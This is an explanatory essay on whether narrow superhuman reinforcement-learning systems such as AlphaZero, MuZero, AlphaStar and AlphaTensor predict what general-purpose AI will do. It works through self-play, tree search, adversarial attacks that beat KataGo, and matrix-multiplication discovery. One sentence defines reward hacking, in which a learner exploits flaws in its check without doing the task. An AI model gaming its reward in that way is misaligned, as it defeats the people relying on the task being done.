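# Narrow superhuman reinforcement-learning systems as precedents for general-purpose AI

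## How trial-and-error learning works, and the conditions it depends on

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did, and training strengthens the choices that led to higher rewards. Over the past decade, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have used RL to build programs that play chess and Go better than any human, that found ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, and that shortened sorting routines programmers had been optimizing for decades. Another, AlphaProof, helped earn a silver-medal score on competition mathematics problems. Each program does one kind of task. Do systems that surpassed human experts in narrow domains show what general-purpose AI will do once it also learns from experience?

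Some of the people who built narrow superhuman systems consider them precedents for general-purpose AI. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, traces a path towards artificial general intelligence from AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at Go. He expects AlphaGo's search and planning methods to be critical, but adds that a general system would have to invent a game as deep as Go, not just find a new move in one. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict that agents learning mostly from their own experience will acquire superhuman capabilities. They concede, however, that earlier RL agents, which mastered one simulated task after another, never moved from closed problems with a precisely defined reward to open-ended ones. Silver was a lead author of DeepMind's chess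 program and Hassabis ran the laboratory, so neither is neutral, and Silver and Sutton's concession deserves at least as much weight as their prediction.

How much we can infer about general-purpose AI from narrow systems depends on why those systems worked. The reasons are easiest to see in a game small enough to follow by hand.

### Learning a small game

Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes. A state is an arrangement of marks on the nine squares, and an action is placing a mark on an empty square. The program receives a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. It keeps a table with one number for each state, called the state's value, which estimates the chance of winning from there. Won positions have a value of 1, lost and drawn positions have a value of 0, and all other positions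 start at 0.5 because the program has no information about them yet. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action. In this example, the program usually moves to the position with the highest value, but occasionally moves at random to reach positions it would otherwise never reach.

After each of its ordinary moves the program corrects the table. It shifts the value of the position it has left, V(s), a little way towards the value of the position it has reached, V(s′):

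V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a small step, say 0.1. Suppose the program passes through position A, then position B, and then wins. In the first game A does not change, because B also stands at 0.5, but B rises to 0.55, since the position after it was a win worth 1. If the same moves occur in a second game, A rises to 0.505, because B now stands higher than A. Over many games the credit for a win travels back to the early moves that made it possible, though nobody ever told the program which moves those were. Against an opponent whose habits stay fixed, and with a step that shrinks on a suitable schedule, the values settle at the true chances of winning under best play.

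A table is enough here because the board has fewer than 20,000 arrangements. Go has about 10^170 positions, so a Go program needs a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers (weights) that can produce an estimate for a new position based on its similarity to positions in its training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go using one network with two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value forecasts the result of the game, which counts as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. AlphaZero also uses tree search, which looks ahead by trying sequences of moves guided by the policy and value, and self-play, in which the program plays against a copy of itself.

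### Reward against imitation

The main alternative to learning from reward is imitation, in which the learner adjusts its weights until its output resembles human demonstrations (records of people doing the task). A chess imitator would learn to predict masters' moves from a database of their games. It may play somewhat better than the average player it copies, because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, but nothing in its training favours a move that no master would consider. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sae Dol, professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move was a mistake. Hassabis recounts that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where the program needed it to win. A judge who scored single moves by human taste would have marked this one down, but a learner trained on the result of the game has no reason to.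 AlphaGo is a mixed case, because it learned from human games before it learned by playing against itself.

A beginner that learns only from reward may never earn any. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program, AlphaDev, to assemble sorting routines one machine instruction at a time, and they point out that a single wrong instruction can invalidate the whole routine. Imitating demonstrations gives a learner somewhere to start. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, found that their program AlphaTensor did substantially better with a mixture of imitation and reward than with either alone. Its demonstrations were generated by a computer rather than by people.

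A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, first learns by imitation. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. Developers then train it to imitate answers that experts wrote, and they apply RL with a reward based on people's judgements. Raters compare answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. More recently, developers have added RL with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code runs.

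Silver and Sutton argue that the human parts of this recipe limit what a model can learn, because it cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose rewarding a system for the measured consequences of its actions, such as exam results for a program that teaches Spanish or carbon dioxide levels for one that works on global warming. They say the world is full of such signals, which is true, but some are much easier to learn from than others. An exam result arrives within months and reflects, at least in part, the program's teaching. Carbon dioxide levels change slowly, and for many reasons unrelated to the program. A program can learn noughts and crosses because it can play thousands of games, each with a quick and indisputable result.

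### Five questions to put to each case

One condition for trial-and-error learning is an exact simulator that can restart from any state at machine speed. A simulator is a program that computes what each action leads to, and it is exact if it never differs from the real task. For chess, the rules are enough to build one. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, so the program could take any position, try a line of play and go back. On 5,000 specialised chips, it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or some 1,360 a second. Restarting matters as much as speed, because looking ahead means returning to the same position and trying something else. A saleswoman who has offended a customer cannot return to the start of the conversation, and if she practises on a simulated customer, she learns what works on the simulation, which may not work on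 real customers.

Trial-and-error learning depends on a quick and reliable verifier, a procedure that decides whether a result is correct or how good it is. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but easy to check, with a novel diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Ideally, everyone agrees what a good solution looks like, and the check takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle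 to become popular, so there are few failures to count. The mechanism is still plausible, because a fast and accurate check allows many corrections to the network, each in roughly the right direction. People can also do some of the checking work in advance by preparing an answer key or a set of tests for a program. If the check has flaws, the learner may earn the reward by exploiting them without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

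One condition is a closed rule set, meaning a complete and fixed statement of the allowed actions and the goal. Chess has one, but a contract negotiation between two firms does not, because either side can bring in a clause, a third party or a lawsuit that nobody had listed. A learner cannot practise against possibilities that its simulator leaves out. Formal mathematics falls in between. In Lean, a formal language and program in which a computer checks every step of a proof, the rules of inference are fixed. But Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who built AlphaProof on Lean, observe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that competition problems stay within a known library of concepts, while research mathematics continually expands the library.

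A learner needs practice problems or opponents at a useful level of difficulty. If every problem is too hard, it never earns a reward, and if every problem is too easy, the reward carries no information. Self-play meets this need in chess, because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner and every game can begin from the same position. Theorem proving has no single starting point from which all other problems follow, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

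A system can start with any amount of human knowledge, but that knowledge determines what its success is evidence of. The knowledge can enter as rules, problems, demonstrations, the design of the network, or pretrained weights (those learned in an earlier stage of training). If a program starts from the rules alone, its success suggests that the same method could work where people have little expertise to copy. AlphaProof uses a learning algorithm modelled on AlphaZero's, but its network was first pretrained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text and then trained to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written. Its later results show that learning from experience can add a great deal to such knowledge, but not how much the system could have achieved without it.

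Chess passes on the first four questions, but a program learning to write good business plans mostly fails them. No simulator computes how customers, rivals and lenders will respond, though an economist could build a rough one. Results take years to arrive and depend partly on luck, since a sound plan may fail in a recession and a foolish one may succeed. A panel of investors could grade plans at once, but the reward would then be human opinion again, with the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. The rules change whenever a regulator acts or a competitor thinks of something new. Only the supply of tasks is partly there, since anyone can invent endless business situations, though without learning how they would have turned out. Business has the advantage on human knowledge, which chess needed very little of. Its textbooks, case histories and old plans largely explain why a language model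 can write a passable plan without having learned by running companies.

### Demonstrations and knowledge, measures and fields

Learning without human demonstrations is easily confused with learning without human knowledge, which is a much stronger claim. AlphaZero saw no human games, and Silver and colleagues describe it as learning *tabula rasa*, with no domain knowledge except the rules of the game. But they also list other knowledge that went into the system: a network whose structure matches the grid of the board, a limit on game length based on the typical length of a game, and random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves. These additions are modest. The rules contributed more than the phrase "except the rules" suggests, because they supplied both the exact simulator and the verifier.

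Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor on demonstrations that no person had produced. Breaking a large array of numbers into a few simple factors is very hard, but multiplying factors out is easy, so a computer can pick factors at random, multiply them, and obtain a problem together with its solution. People still contributed the insight that the task is easy in reverse, and they turned matrix multiplication into a game.

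"Superhuman" means better than the best human result on a stated measure, and the claim applies only to that measure. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. The result holds in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, but not for ordinary numbers. Fewer multiplications also don't necessarily make a program faster. AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions against 18 in the human benchmark, and its routine for five items has 42 against 46. For four items, Mankowitz and colleagues report a tie at 28. "Superhuman at sorting" would therefore be too broad a description, and "superhuman at programming" would be broader still, because programming includes deciding what to build and for whom, which has no agreed measure. AlphaProof was not superhuman even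 on its own measure. Together with a second program that handled geometry, and with days of computing time, it scored 28 points out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal and below the best human contestants.

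## AlphaZero: chess, shogi and Go learned by self-play

Board games suit trial-and-error learning better than almost any other task. DeepMind also removed human demonstrations from its Go systems in stages, which makes it possible to see what the demonstrations contributed.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 used two neural networks. Researchers trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with RL on games against itself. They trained a value network to predict who would win those games. During a match, tree search used the policy network to narrow down the moves to consider. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and with rollouts, which are fast, rough games played out to the end. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sae Dol in March 2016, worked in much the same way.

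AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Okun reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, that its networks learned from games its predecessors had played against themselves. DeepMind also trained Master on human games and gave it hand-designed descriptions of the board.

Later that year Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It used no human games and began with random weights. Its only input was the stones on the board, a single network gave both the policy and the value, and the search used no rollouts. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for months, and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and the resulting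 player beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

We can't infer from the 100–0 score how much human games had held AlphaGo back, because other things changed too, including the network design. DeepMind (2017) gave most of the credit to the new algorithm. But when Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player who is 200 Elo points ahead wins about 75% of games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185 after 40 days of training, so network design may explain much of the gap.

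For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves in a database of human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. Learning from reward alone therefore produced a stronger player than imitation alone. The experiment does not show whether learning from human games first and then from reward would produce a weaker player than reward alone, because the imitating network had no RL afterwards.

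AlphaGo Zero's play suggests that self-play may produce different knowledge of Go than learning from human play does. The system rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Yet it was late to learn ladders, a type of capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost at once.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go, after its designers removed the parts that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data by eight by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't work in chess because pawns move only forwards. It had also estimated the chance of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected result, because chess games often end in draws. Apart from the amount of random exploration and the learning-rate schedule, the settings were the same for all three games, but DeepMind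 trained a separate network for each.

### The training loop

In self-play, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through positions already examined until it reaches a new one. The network then outputs a policy and a value, v, for that position. The program works back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including v in the move's average value. It flips the sign of v at each step, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

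At each position s on the way down, the simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, and N(s) is the number of visits to the position. The factor C(s) = 1.25 + ln[(1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652] grows very slowly. Straka (2024) notes in a university lecture, *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, that the designers published no experiments to support these constants.

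Suppose that a position has had 100 visits and offers three moves. C(s) is then about 1.255 and √N(s) is 10.

| Move | Network probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 70 | +0.10 | 0.088 | 0.188 |
| Y | 0.30 | 25 | +0.05 | 0.145 | 0.195 |
| Z | 0.20 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.418 | 0.218 |

The simulation takes Z, the move with the worst average, because five visits are too few to rule it out. Suppose the network values the new position after Z at −0.50 for the player who is choosing. Z now has six visits and an average of −0.25, its score falls to 0.110, and the next simulation takes Y. If the value had been +0.40, Z would have scored 0.260 and received another visit. The second term therefore favors moves that have few visits or to which the network gives a high prior probability, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate.

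When the simulations are over, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than average value, because a high average over only a few visits may be a fluke. A move with hundreds of visits has kept its score through repeated checks. According to Straka, for the first 30 moves of a self-play game the program picks at random in proportion to the visit counts, and after that it always takes the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the starting position of each search, so that it sometimes examines moves to which the network gives low probability.

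At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The program stores every position together with z and with π, the share of visits that each move received. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast v with the result. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's visit shares π. The third, scaled by a small constant c, discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games. In the example above, if the search had stopped at 100 visits, π would be 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 against the network's 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The second term would be 0.867, and it would reach its minimum of 0.746 if the network matched the search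 exactly. If the network's forecast was +0.10 and the player won, the first term would be 0.81. Training would raise the forecast a little and shift probability towards X.

So the policy learns by imitating the program's own search. This works only because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Each game's final result also matters, because without it the network would have no evidence about which positions are worth reaching.

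### Hours, games and matches

The fullest account of AlphaZero's results is *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018 by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. They measured how long each network had to train to surpass an existing champion program in games at one second per move, and then played longer matches with the finished networks.

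| Game | Time to pass an existing program | Full training time | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 4 hours | 9 hours | against Stockfish: 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2 hours | 12 hours | against Elmo: won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, 30 hours | 13 days | against the three-day AlphaGo Zero: won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's opponents were all programs, including Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. This hardly matters in chess, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997 and programs kept improving for two decades. AlphaZero must have passed human level in chess before the four-hour mark, though the paper doesn't give a time. In Go, AlphaGo Lee is a reasonable stand-in for a top professional because it had beaten one.

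Training took only hours because DeepMind used so much hardware. Nine hours on the 5,000 chips that generated the games is about five years on one chip, and 16 more chips trained the network. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play AlphaZero's 44 million. Any inference about how quickly general AI might pass human level has to account for this amount of practice as well as the training time. Training time also varies between runs of the same algorithm. In a December 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, compared with 30 hours in *Science*.

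AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in chess, and Stockfish about 60 million. Stockfish judges positions with a formula that experts wrote and tuned, and its search assumes that each side always plays its best move, so one large misjudgement deep in the tree can distort its evaluation of the current position. AlphaZero averages over many evaluations, so some of its network's mistakes cancel out. Many chess programmers had thought Stockfish's kind of search was inherently better for chess, and AlphaZero's results count against that belief.

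### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The *Science* match was DeepMind's second attempt at a fair contest. In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, but chess programmers objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although part of Stockfish's strength comes from choosing when to use more time. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. At 70 million positions a second, it would examine over four billion in a minute, and one gigabyte could hold only a fraction of them. It was also not the newest version, and it played without a book of prepared openings, which chess engines normally use.

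For the *Science* paper, the researchers gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won the 1,000-game match. It also won further matches from common human openings, from the championship's opening positions, against the latest development version of Stockfish, and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

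The objections had some force. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the first match was short and the setups differed in several ways. The conditions of the first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, but they were not the reason it won.

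The complaint that AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on unequal hardware is hard to settle. AlphaZero used four chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish could not use, and there is no agreed way to compare the two kinds of hardware. DeepMind also ran every match itself and never released the program, but outsiders have since tested the method. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) mention in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, won a cup in the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2023.

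### Superhuman against which opponents?

All of these matches pitted AlphaZero against programs that were trying to play well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) tested an opponent that only looked for mistakes. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

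Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture.

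The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Players have also used the trick against several other Go programs. Wang and colleagues report that another group trained an opponent that won 65% of its games against a replica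 of AlphaZero searching 800 positions per move.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to repair the weakness. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games started from positions in which the trap was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against a repaired network, and it used a slightly different version of the ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

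Tseng and colleagues followed these repairs through later versions of KataGo and added two repairs of their own. A new adversary won 65% of games against the strongest KataGo network of late 2023 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Another won 91% at 512 positions per move with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Yet against the May 2024 network, the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, another adversary with a larger ring won 56% of games even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

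They also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Wu had suspected that KataGo might fail to recognise a ring stretching across much of the board because its network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. To test this, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks, in 78% of games. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that neither side would create.

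KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play ordinary Go, which is what the Elo ratings measure, but its worst results against a determined opponent are not superhuman. The test is harsher than any that human players face, because nobody can freeze a professional and play millions of games against her in search of a flaw, and she would change her play after the first strange defeat. The repairs also helped somewhat, since attacks on the repaired networks generally won less often, and any one known attack is easy to defend against. But a novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, while KataGo trained on many examples and still failed on variations that look nearly the same to a person.

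### Giving up the rules, and keeping the replays

Two later DeepMind programs show what happens when some of AlphaZero's advantages are missing. AlphaZero's lookahead used the rules of the game to compute the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses of the rules with a neural network.

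MuZero converts each observation into an internal summary, a list of numbers. A second part of the network takes a summary and a possible action and predicts the next summary and the reward. A third part produces a policy and a value from a summary. The search runs on these summaries, so MuZero does not have to predict what the board or screen will look like. In training, it predicts five steps ahead along the moves actually played and adjusts its weights to match the rewards, the search's choices and the later results. This lets its model leave out details that don't affect the decision.

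MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. The same method set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, its learned model remained reliable in searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the model being less accurate in Atari than in Go.

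MuZero learned "without the rules" only in the sense that it did not consult an exact simulator while planning. The real game still supplied the legal moves at each turn and the correct result at the end. MuZero also played an enormous number of games, and its largest Atari run used 20 billion frames of play. This unlimited, fast and error-free practice is much harder to obtain where each attempt takes place in a laboratory or an office. The published version also assumed that each action has one definite outcome, and it did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

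StarCraft II, a video game of economic planning and war, has hidden information because each player sees only part of the map. Both sides also act at the same time, and a game involves thousands of small decisions. A program that begins with random actions would rarely build a working economy, let alone an army, so self-play from nothing would mostly match one incompetent player against another. DeepMind therefore returned to human data for AlphaStar, first training it to imitate replays of human games and then using the replays during RL to keep it near strategies that people use. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of ranked players, which is a weaker result than beating everyone.

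AlphaStar also practised against a league of varied opponents, some of them meant to expose its weaknesses, rather than only against its latest version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a population trained this way may be harder to exploit than a system trained by plain self-play, although it takes more computing, and nobody has yet shown that it would have protected KataGo from exploitation.

### The five questions

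AlphaZero had an exact simulator, which it used both to generate practice games and to look ahead. MuZero's results suggest that a learner can look ahead without one, at least in games, but they don't show whether it can also do without one for generating practice games. The rules were an ideal verifier because they determine the result of every finished game immediately and beyond dispute. However, they check only whether the program beat its current opponent, and KataGo's value network could rate a win as almost certain in a position that a novice would know was lost.

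The rules were fully specified, including those that KataGo's adversaries exploited. The adversaries won with legal moves, so a complete set of rules does not guarantee that a learner has explored what they permit. Self-play supplied an endless stream of opponents at the right level, but this is the condition that the KataGo attacks call most into question, because opponents of equal strength are not necessarily varied.

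AlphaZero needed little human knowledge beyond the rules, so the claim that it surpassed people without copying them is stronger than for AlphaGo or AlphaStar. Its success depended on games in which even a beginner playing at random gets a win, a loss or a draw every time. StarCraft II also ends in a clear result, but useful choices are so rare among the possible ones that DeepMind used human replays to train AlphaStar.

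## AlphaTensor: a search for cheaper matrix multiplication

Chess and Go already had rules that suited trial-and-error learning, but Fawzi and colleagues had to design a game for AlphaTensor. They designed it so that every completed game gives a correct algorithm for multiplying matrices, and shorter games give algorithms that use fewer scalar multiplications.

### Why the number of multiplications matters

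The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, computes each entry of the result C from a row of A and a column of B. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The four entries take eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven multiplications. His method first computes seven products:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁, m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

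m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂), m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

It then combines them:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅, c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄, c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Expanding m₃ + m₅ gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The middle terms cancel and leave the correct c₁₂.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions, so it is inefficient for single numbers. It saves work on large matrices because the a's and b's can themselves be matrices. Suppose we cut two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices into four blocks each. The formulas still hold because they always keep factors from A to the left of factors from B, and order matters in matrix multiplication. Adding two blocks takes about 262,000 additions, while multiplying them by the school method takes 134 million multiplications. Avoiding one block multiplication therefore saves more work than many extra block additions add. We can then apply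 the same method to the blocks, and to the blocks within them. After ten rounds the total is 7¹⁰, or about 282 million multiplications, against 1.07 billion for the school method.

A scheme that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications lets us multiply N × N matrices with about N to the power logₙR multiplications. The exponent is 3 for the school method and log₂7, or about 2.807, for Strassen's. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, which gives the same exponent as one round. A 4 × 4 scheme with 47 would lower the exponent to about 2.778 and reduce the 1,024 × 1,024 example to 229 million multiplications.

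Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications. For 3 × 3 matrices, Julian Laderman worked out by hand a scheme that uses 23, which he published in 1976. Nobody has found a scheme that uses fewer or proved that none exists.

### From an algorithm to a game

Mathematicians had long known that a multiplication scheme is equivalent to a way of taking apart a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices the tensor is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube whose three directions correspond to the entries of A, B and C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A and B entries appears in the school formula for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1.

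Each multiplication in a scheme involves three choices: which entries of A to add up, which entries of B to add up, and which entries of C receive the product. We can write these choices as three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, which define a simple cube whose cell (i, j, k) holds uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. A scheme is correct exactly when its simple cubes add up to the original cube.

Fawzi and colleagues devised TensorGame, in which the player starts from the original cube. On each move, the player chooses a u, a v and a w, and the game subtracts the resulting simple cube. The player wins by reaching a cube of zeros, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

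Strassen's m₃ shows why the game is hard. This product feeds c₁₂ and c₂₂, so its simple cube has four non-zero cells, and only one of them matches a 1 in the original. Subtracting it clears that cell but makes three zero cells non-zero, which raises the number of non-zero cells from eight to ten. A school-method move, such as a₁₁ × b₁₂ feeding c₁₂, clears one cell and changes no others. A player who made only school-method moves would need eight, so finishing in seven requires some moves that, like m₃, add non-zero cells.

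When the cube reaches zero, the moves add up to the original cube. This guarantees that the resulting algorithm multiplies every possible pair of matrices correctly, so the result needs no separate check. A chess win, by contrast, only shows that a line of play worked against one opponent.

### Training

The program receives a reward of −1 for every move, so its total reward is minus the number of multiplications. A game stops after 125 moves. If the cube is not yet zero, the total is reduced further by an upper bound on the number of moves still needed, so that the program never gains by reaching the move limit.

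AlphaTensor learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's search considers every legal move, and TensorGame has too many for that. For 4 × 4 matrices, a move consists of 48 coefficients, each a whole number from −2 to 2 in ordinary arithmetic, so there are more than 10³³ possible moves. Most of the interesting cases have over a trillion possible moves, while Go has a few hundred. AlphaTensor's network therefore samples 32 candidate moves for a position, and the search compares only those.

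AlphaTensor also estimates value differently from AlphaZero, whose network predicts the average result. AlphaTensor's network predicts a range of possible scores, and its search uses roughly the top quarter of that range, because AlphaTensor has no opponent and the researchers care only about its best game.

Another change exploits a symmetry of the problem. We can write the same multiplication in different coordinates, which is called a change of basis. This changes the numbers in the cube but not the smallest possible number of moves, and any solution converts back into one of equal length for the original cube. Fawzi and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes of basis and had the program play in all of them, since a short solution in any one was enough.

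The program also learned from synthetic demonstrations. Each is a cube built by adding up random moves, so the moves that take it apart are already known. Fawzi and colleagues generated five million of these cubes and trained the network to recover the moves. The demonstrations made up 90% of the training data for the first 10,000 training steps. After that they made up 25%, with 70% coming from the program's own games and 5% from its best past games.

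The random cubes have different properties from the matrix multiplication cube, so the demonstrations could not supply an answer directly, but they still greatly improved the search. Fawzi and colleagues repeated the search for a 4 × 4 scheme in ordinary arithmetic with parts of the system switched off. Without synthetic demonstrations, the program found nothing better than the 64 multiplications of the school method. Trained on demonstrations alone, it reached 60, and without changes of basis it reached 58. The complete system reached 49, equal to Strassen. Reward alone eventually beat imitation in AlphaGo's successors, but in TensorGame it produced no improvement on the school method, probably because an untrained program so rarely finishes a game in fewer moves than that method needs.

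DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), presents AlphaTensor as starting without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. That is accurate, since it rediscovered Strassen's scheme without being shown it, but it did have millions of worked examples of the general skill it needed.

### What it found

After about a week of training, with 1,600 copies of the program generating games, AlphaTensor matched or beat the lowest known number of multiplications for every matrix size it tried, up to 5 × 5. Besides the 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications modulo 2, it found a 5 × 5 scheme modulo 2 with 96, two fewer than the previous record. In ordinary arithmetic, it multiplied a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, compared with 100 for the standard method and 80 for the best earlier scheme.

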